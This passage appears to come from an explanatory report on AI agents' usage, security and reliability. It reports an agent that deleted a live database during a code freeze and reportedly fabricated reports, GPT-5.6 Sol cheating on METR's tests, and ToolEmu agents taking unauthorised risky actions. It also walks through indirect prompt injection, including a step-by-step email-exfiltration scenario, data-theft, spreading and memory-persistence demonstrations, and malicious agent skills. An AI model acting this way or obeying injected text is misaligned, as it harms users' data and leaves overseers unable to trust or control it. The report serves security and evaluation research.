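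Johnston and colleagues give a more detailed picture. They work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and they had access to its usage data. They compared Codex with ordinary ChatGPT in three groups of users in the weeks before June 11, 2026:

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of all output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
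| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

All three groups could use OpenAI's agent, yet adoption ranged from under 1% to nearly everyone. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends heavily on the setting, including access to the right files, the workers' skills and whether anyone has time to review the results. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits. If popularity depends this much on circumstances, we can't infer much about GPT-4's ability from the low usage of plugins in 2023, or measure Codex's reliability by its high usage now.

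The token figures also exaggerate the shift towards agents. Under 1% of personal users accounted for 16.5% of the output in their group, because an agent generates plans, code and tool calls that its user may never read. The products also overlap, since about 60% of Codex's turns used an outside tool, as did 22% of ChatGPT's.

People are giving Codex bigger jobs. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. An automated classifier estimated those hours from the requests, so the figure shows that users are becoming more ambitious, and perhaps more trusting, but it doesn't measure how many of the long jobs Codex finished correctly.

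Supervising agents has become a burden. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from keeping up with several at once. If four agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, their user has to make 24 decisions an hour and will probably start approving things without reading them. ChatGPT Work's auto-review feature uses a model to check important actions before they happen. OpenAI's launch post gives no figures for how often it catches a mistake.

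## Attacks on assistants connected to tools

Once an assistant can read email and act on it, anyone who knows the user's address can try to give it orders, an attack called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions, the plugin descriptions and the contents of every message as one stream of text, and predicts what should come next. The harness can label the parts, but nothing in the network guarantees that the model will treat one part as orders and another only as information.

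Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email:

1. The harness fetches the messages and adds them to the model's text.
2. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage addressed to the assistant. The user may not see it, for example because the letters have the same colour as the background.
3. The model mistakes the passage for part of its task and writes a tool call that forwards private messages to the stranger.
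4. The harness carries out the call, which has the same format as a legitimate one.
5. The model writes the summary, and the user notices nothing.

Anthropic gives a similar example in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions. An assistant that cannot send anything might still write a false summary, but the stranger would find it harder to get the mail.

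### Early demonstrations

Before the plugin launch, OpenAI's staff and outside testers found that a plugin without safeguards could send fraudulent email, carry out prompt injection, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information it received. OpenAI did not say how many attempts the testers made or how many succeeded, so the findings show only which kinds of attack were possible.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in web pages on their own computer and opening them in Microsoft's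 browser. Among other things, they demonstrated the following:

- **Data theft.** Bing Chat made friendly conversation with a researcher posing as a journalist, learned his name and urged him to follow a link that contained it. The hidden text set this goal but did not specify how to persuade him.
- **Spreading.** A mock email assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the malicious message to them, where it could take over other assistants.
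- **Persistence.** Another mock assistant saved part of an attack in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally, until the user asked it to reread the last conversation.

Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same prompts when it found them on a page. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective when the researchers embedded them in larger programs. These demonstrations show that the weakness existed, but not how often an attack would succeed.

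Persistence was still a problem three years later. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days that July, using methods that included poisoned memory.

### An audit of 268 plugins

A plugin's description is in the model's input from the start of the conversation, while a web page has to reach the model through a search or a link. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They downloaded each plugin's descriptions and privacy policy and read them for signs of possible attacks. When a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tested it in ChatGPT.

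| What the plugin might be able to do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example with misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's computer | 2 |

The session takeovers are the closest to prompt injection. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. With AMZPRO switched on, ChatGPT replied in English to a question written in another language, even though the user had not called the plugin. This did little harm, but a plugin could have changed something more important in the same way.

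The description of Expedia's ChatGPT plugin included an instruction to use it for every travel question. When researchers also enabled two competing plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred. Another plugin, ChatSSHPlug, asked users for the password or private key to their servers.

These counts measure risk rather than proven abuse. The researchers did not carry out attacks, and they point out that a bug or careless design could explain what they saw. Expedia's motive was presumably to attract customers. The audit could also have missed abuse, because plugins ran on their developers' servers, where outsiders could not see what happened to the data.

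OpenAI told the researchers that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and said the issues also put users and other plugins at risk. At least one plugin's developer had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Companies now publish how often attacks succeed, but the rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

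If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower, at 63%, probably because attacks succeed easily in some situations and almost always fail in others. An attacker who fails 50 times in one of the harder situations will probably fail the next 50 times too.

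Gray Swan has since built a newer benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes. It consists of 28 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to cause serious harm such as data theft or an unwanted payment. Its 1,130 attacks came from a public competition, and the organisers kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
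|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards that would favour the competitors. Performance against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a model would handle an attacker who adapts to it, so Anthropic also ran tests with adaptive attackers. The table below gives the results with extended reasoning switched on.

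| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
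| Browsing | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, fewer than 1% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one worked in a third of the scenarios. The attacking program had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. In the browsing test, professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose situations in which the model was certain to see the attacks. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, compared with 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, so a more capable model does not necessarily resist attacks better.

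The Decoder's headline about the last row, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes too far. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, more carefully argues that preventing the attack is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

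Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 in three versions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most resistant, with 20.0% of attackers succeeding within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Sol was the least resistant, with an average attack success rate of 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so content from tools remains the greater vulnerability.

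### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's users can extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions for particular tasks. People share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Skills are riskier than the plugins of 2023 because the agent often has access to its owner's files and passwords.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a large attack on the registry. Koi Security disclosed it on February 1, 2026, and within days another group of investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

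*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives different counts, with 335 known malicious skills and a registry of more than 5,700. *After the Party* (2026), a later paper, reports that three security scanners had all checked 61,990 skills and gave conflicting results for 23,702 of them, or 38%. Unless the scanners define a bad skill differently, at least one was wrong in each of those cases, so there is no reliable total.

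The security company Ox Security looked at a wider range of software between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 44% of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious contained instructions for the agent to send data out, and 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, the behaviour conventional security tools look for. These percentages cover only the flagged skills, so they do not show how common bad skills are.

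It is even harder to say how many people such attacks have harmed. Download counts don't show how many people ClawHavoc affected, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an attack on a security company's customer. Someone had planted a file of instructions for coding agents in the customer's downloads folder, and the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company's researchers then got the attack to work on both Codex and Claude Code. This shows that criminals are trying the method and that current products are vulnerable to it, but one case from a company that sells protection cannot show how often such attacks happen.

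Researchers can't estimate the real-world harm from laboratory success rates alone. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can practise on the exact scenario and try many times, while real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. On the other hand, one poisoned web page can reach every agent that reads it. If a million agents read a page whose attack works 0.2% of the time, the attack will succeed against about 2,000 of them. Researchers would also need to know how often agents meet such pages in ordinary use, which none of these tests measures.

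### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to give the assistant fewer permissions, as OpenAI did at the plugin launch, but the assistant can then do less for its owner. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off internet access limited what the code interpreter could do, and that restricting browsing to fetching pages reduced some risks without eliminating them. Greshake and colleagues explain one reason some risk remains, which is that an assistant can leak stolen data by including it in the address of a page it requests. Neither source measures how much restricting permissions reduces the risk.

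Figures reported by VentureBeat suggest that the success of an attack can depend heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The tasks differed as well as the permissions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the restrictions.

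Asking the user to confirm is a less drastic measure. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url, which detects when an assistant is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees exactly what would be sent and has to approve it, or the software blocks the transfer. There seem to be no good public figures on how many attacks users catch this way or how much time the requests take. The benefit depends on whether people read the requests, and someone who supervises several agents may not. Bing Chat's friendly conversation with the supposed journalist also suggests that a hijacked assistant could persuade its user to approve a transfer.

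Developers can also train a model to resist attacks by running automated attack programs against it and retraining it on the attacks that work. Training on more attacks does not necessarily make a better defence, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) explains. Researchers ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained one copy of the model on the attacks collected from each program, then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original was known to be weak.

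| Attack program | Working attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried. With only 40 tasks, some of the gap could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the attack programs kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist little else. The patched KataGo also kept losing to new ring attacks.

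PIPETTE, a training method, rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average after this training. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. Such training can make an agent abandon its task whenever something looks suspicious, but PIPETTE avoided that. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

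A separate filter can remove suspicious text before the model reads it, but it may also remove text the user needs. PromptGuard, one such filter, discards the entire email or document it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard.

Anthropic combines a check on incoming text with a second check that can block dangerous tool calls. Together they reduced the success rate of browsing attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that, with 100 attempts per environment, early safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones brought it down to 1.4%. These figures don't measure how often the checks block something the user wanted.

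Filters and training both rely on a model to recognise an attack. A stricter design would prevent untrusted text from choosing actions. Iqbal and colleagues propose running each plugin in isolation, with fixed rules for what it may pass to the others. With this design, AMZPRO could not have changed conversations in which nobody used it. The researchers did not build or test the design, and the isolation would make it harder for plugins to work together.

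For the email assistant, the harness could fix the permitted actions before the model opens any messages. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant could only read mail and answer the user. A hidden passage could still distort the summary, but it could not make the assistant forward anything. This restriction would also rule out some ordinary requests. If a user asked the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email said, the harness would have to block the request because the email would determine the action.

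## How often agents succeed when a task is repeated or lengthened

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. But agents can sometimes repair their mistakes. If this agent repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of its steps leave an error unrepaired, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰). It would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, compared with 0.6% if it repaired nothing.

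These calculations assume that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. That is often false, as Gemini's long search for tea in Pokémon Blue shows. Mistakes can also cluster in the harder tasks, which raises the share of tasks completed. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its 20-step tasks and 90% of the steps right in the other half. It averages 95% a step, but it completes 56% of the tasks rather than the 36% expected if every task had the same 95% rate. The success rate for single steps is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent finishes a task, so researchers have to test whole tasks.

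### GAIA and WebArena

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad tests of assistants with tools. It has 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, each with one short correct answer that software can check. Level 1 questions, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, take at most one tool and up to about five steps. Level 2 questions take several tools and roughly five to ten steps. Level 3 questions can take any number of tools and steps. One of them starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks who, in the astronaut group of the one who appears smaller, spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was.

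People answered 92% of the questions correctly and took 6 to 17 minutes per question, depending on the difficulty level. GPT-4 with ChatGPT plugins scored 15% overall, with about 30% on the easiest level and 0% on the hardest. This score overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose the plugins by hand for each question. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

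Auto-GPT, which let GPT-4 choose its own tools, did much worse. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, lists Auto-GPT's scores as 15% on level 1, under 1% on level 2 and 0% on level 3, or 5% overall. GPT-4 without any tools got 4%. Mialon and colleagues suspected that Auto-GPT's low scores were partly due to its prompts and settings. The results fall steeply as the number of steps increases, as compounding errors would predict, but the longer questions also need more kinds of tools, so length can't explain the whole drop.

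As of October 2025, Claude Opus 4 had the highest score in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), 64.8% on the 165 questions with public answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered one fewer question correctly and cost less than a fifth as much to run. Researchers were still using those questions in 2026 to test newer models, which have probably passed 64.8%. But an agent with a browser might find the answers online, so a high score is now weaker evidence of ability than it would have been in 2023.

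GAIA grades only answers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also tests whether agents can change things on websites. It has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map and add the route to a file in the right code project. Software checks the contents of that file, so the agent can complete the task by any method. The best agent based on GPT-4 succeeded in 14.41% of the tasks and people in 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at exploring and at recovering from failures.

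There seems to be no reliable 2026 score for the full set of tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) explains that many of the original tasks are impossible, and several groups have switched to WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks. Scores on the subset are not comparable with the original score of 14.41%.

### Succeeding every time in τ-bench

A customer service agent gets the same kinds of requests all day, so a company that uses one needs to know whether it will handle a request correctly every time. An average success rate over many different tasks doesn't show this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

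Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose both succeed in 60% of their attempts. Agent A has a 60% chance on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 20% chance on the rest.

| | Average success | All four attempts succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 0.6⁴ = 13% | 97% |
| Agent B | 60% | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 50% | 80% |

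The last column shows an older measure, pass@k, which suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the one attempt that worked. It ranks the agents in the opposite order, but Agent B is a much better choice for customer service, particularly if the company can find out which half of the tasks it can do.

In practice, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and estimate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

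where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a task succeeded in six of eight runs, C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average because a small sample exaggerates how much success rates vary.

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays a customer with a fixed request, and the agent must handle it by calling tools that read and change a database. The agent also gets a document with the company's rules, such as a limit of one exchange per order. At the end, software compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. There are 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

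OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, completed an average of 61% of shop tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task eight times in a row was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o was partly like Agent B, handling some requests almost every time and others rarely.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55%, the agent gave a tool or the customer wrong details; in 25%, it made the wrong decision, often by breaking a rule; and in 19%, it completed only part of a longer request. When they removed the rules from the prompt, GPT-4o's score in the shop fell by only about four percentage points, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. At the airline, where the rules are less intuitive, its score fell from 33% to 11%.

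The airline figures understate what the models could do, since a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys. The scoring can also be too generous. An agent that makes the right refund without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules, but it leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asks.

### METR's time horizon

Tests like GAIA become less useful once most models do well on them. A time horizon can go on rising, because it measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluation organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

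chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%.

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
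| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they now grow by a factor of about ten a year and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The rows above aren't strictly comparable, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March.

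The individual figures are also rough. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. The problem is worse at the top of the scale. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The "at least 16 hours" figure is therefore a lower bound that reflects the test's shortage of hard tasks.

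A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much faster. The horizon applies only to the kinds of work METR tested. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do noticeably worse on messier work, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

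An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This is again closer to Agent B than to Agent A.

### Counting cheating as failure or success

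An agent can also pass one of METR's tests by exploiting a loophole, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored points without finishing the race. METR uses keywords and language models to search the runs for signs of this, and people review whatever the search flags. Runs where the agent cheated normally count as failures.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision mattered more than anything else in the measurement. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. R&D World lists the three results:

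| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Leaving the runs out removes most of the evidence about several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide range. METR considers none of the three figures robust and doesn't think the model is far ahead of its competitors.

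Counting cheating as failure makes sense for users, who want the task done. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the method may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Any cheating that METR misses, however, counts as success and raises the measured time horizon.

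### Testing a constant failure rate

An agent that can do a day's work half the time might be expected to do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a simple reason why it usually can't. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it gets through both only 25% of the time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

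chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

If an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, doubling the length squares that chance. The 80% horizon is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord argued that a good fit to this formula would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

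The model was about right for the best agent of early 2025 and clearly wrong for a later one:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon was 0.09, while Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 0.32. Ord's model predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, and METR's curve gives 80%. On long tasks, METR's curve predicts more success than Ord's model does. At twice the 50% horizon, it gives a success rate of about 40%, compared with 25% for Ord's model.

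People also depart from the model in this way. Those who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes.

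Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. The title suggests that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. That would help anyone who wants to use agents for long jobs.

A less encouraging explanation, which Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote, is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the half-life is one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the others. Across all tasks, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that survive ten hours, only 7% fail in the next hour, because almost all attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. The average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards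 of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises during each task.

Repeating tasks can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant as a task goes on. If each task has its own constant failure rate, doubling its length squares the chance of success, and so does requiring two successful runs. The chance of two successes should therefore equal the chance of one success on a task twice as long, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If two successes are more common than one success at double the length, failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. By the same reasoning, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary horizon, the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's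 data, in which the four-run length was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

Zhao's own analysis found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. In METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. The same comparison, which used runs started at different times, was possible for five models in the newer data, and the evidence pointed to a rising rate for three of them. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks with measured human times, it pointed to a rising rate for none of ten models. The method assumes that runs are independent and that tasks vary equally in difficulty at every length. Even a clear rise could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute, not that agents get worse as they work. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task. For now, Ord's constant failure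 rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly, and the evidence doesn't justify expecting agents to become more dependable the longer they work.

### Whether reliability has kept up

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled, from 15 to 27 minutes. This compares only two models, and the figures are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 in METR's current data. In the original study, which ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both horizons had doubled about every seven months, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which might matter more to a business, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

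Several researchers now report reliability separately from the average success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. It also compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent. The average could stay at 60% while the agent got better at ten tasks and worse at ten others, and a user who depends on one of those tasks would notice.

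The broadest comparison is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, using GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but the study's overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

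The details are more mixed:

- **Repeated runs.** Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. This happened even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, where the model allowed it. Small rounding differences on busy servers can be enough to change an answer.
- **Rewording.** Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the same request came in different words.
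- **Confidence.** Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better. On GAIA, though, they had become no better at telling which particular answers were wrong.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is less surprising given that the score counts failing every time as consistent. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on a task drops from 0.64 to 0 on the consistency score, although its user is better off. If it then improves to 90%, its score returns to 0.64, but its chance of succeeding four times in a row has risen from 6% to 66%. Users may therefore be getting correct results more dependably than in 2024, even though the reliability score has risen slowly. But the slow rise does mean that agents have not become better at repeating a success, handling a reworded request or recognising their own errors to the same degree that they have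 become more accurate.

Failures matter less when someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with a 90% success rate can be useful because a programmer reviews what it writes. An agent that issues refunds by itself at the same success rate gets one in ten wrong, and the customer may be the first to notice. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, but their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

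## Actions beyond the instructions in simulated tests and incident reports

An agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it. It may delete, send or buy something the user never authorised while carrying out an ordinary request. Researchers can't safely test for this on real bank accounts, and building a realistic copy of every tool takes a lot of work.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, had GPT-4 simulate the tools instead. Their system, ToolEmu, works like this:

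1. The researchers describe each tool in text, including the inputs it accepts and what it returns. They don't write a working program.
2. The agent receives a request and writes tool calls as usual.
3. GPT-4 reads the description, the call and the record so far, and makes up a plausible result, such as a bank balance or an error message.
4. When the agent finishes, another GPT-4 prompt reads the whole record and scores how risky the agent's actions were.

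The imagined users mean no harm, but their requests leave out something important. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete the old backups without saying which ones are old. A careful agent would list the files and ask instead of guessing. In one version of the test, the simulator also set up circumstances that made agents more likely to make the mistake the researchers were looking for. The failure rates are therefore not estimates for everyday use.

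In 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, an agent running on GPT-4 took risky actions 39.4% of the time. Adding safety requirements to its prompt reduced this to 23.9%, the lowest rate in the study.

Because a language model both invented the results and judged the agent, Ruan and colleagues asked people to check a sample of runs. These reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu had identified could really happen. If the same share held for the safest agent, its failure rate would fall from 23.9% to about 16%, not counting any failures the evaluator missed. The researchers also tried to reproduce seven severe failures on a real computer terminal and succeeded with six. This took eight hours, compared with under 15 minutes in the simulation.

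### The Replit database

A July 2025 case resembled ToolEmu's scenarios but involved a real database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent reportedly deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. He says it then fabricated reports and user data (SFist, 2025).

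A freeze is about as clear as an instruction gets, so vague instructions can't explain what the agent did. But the freeze existed only as text that the model read, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the database.

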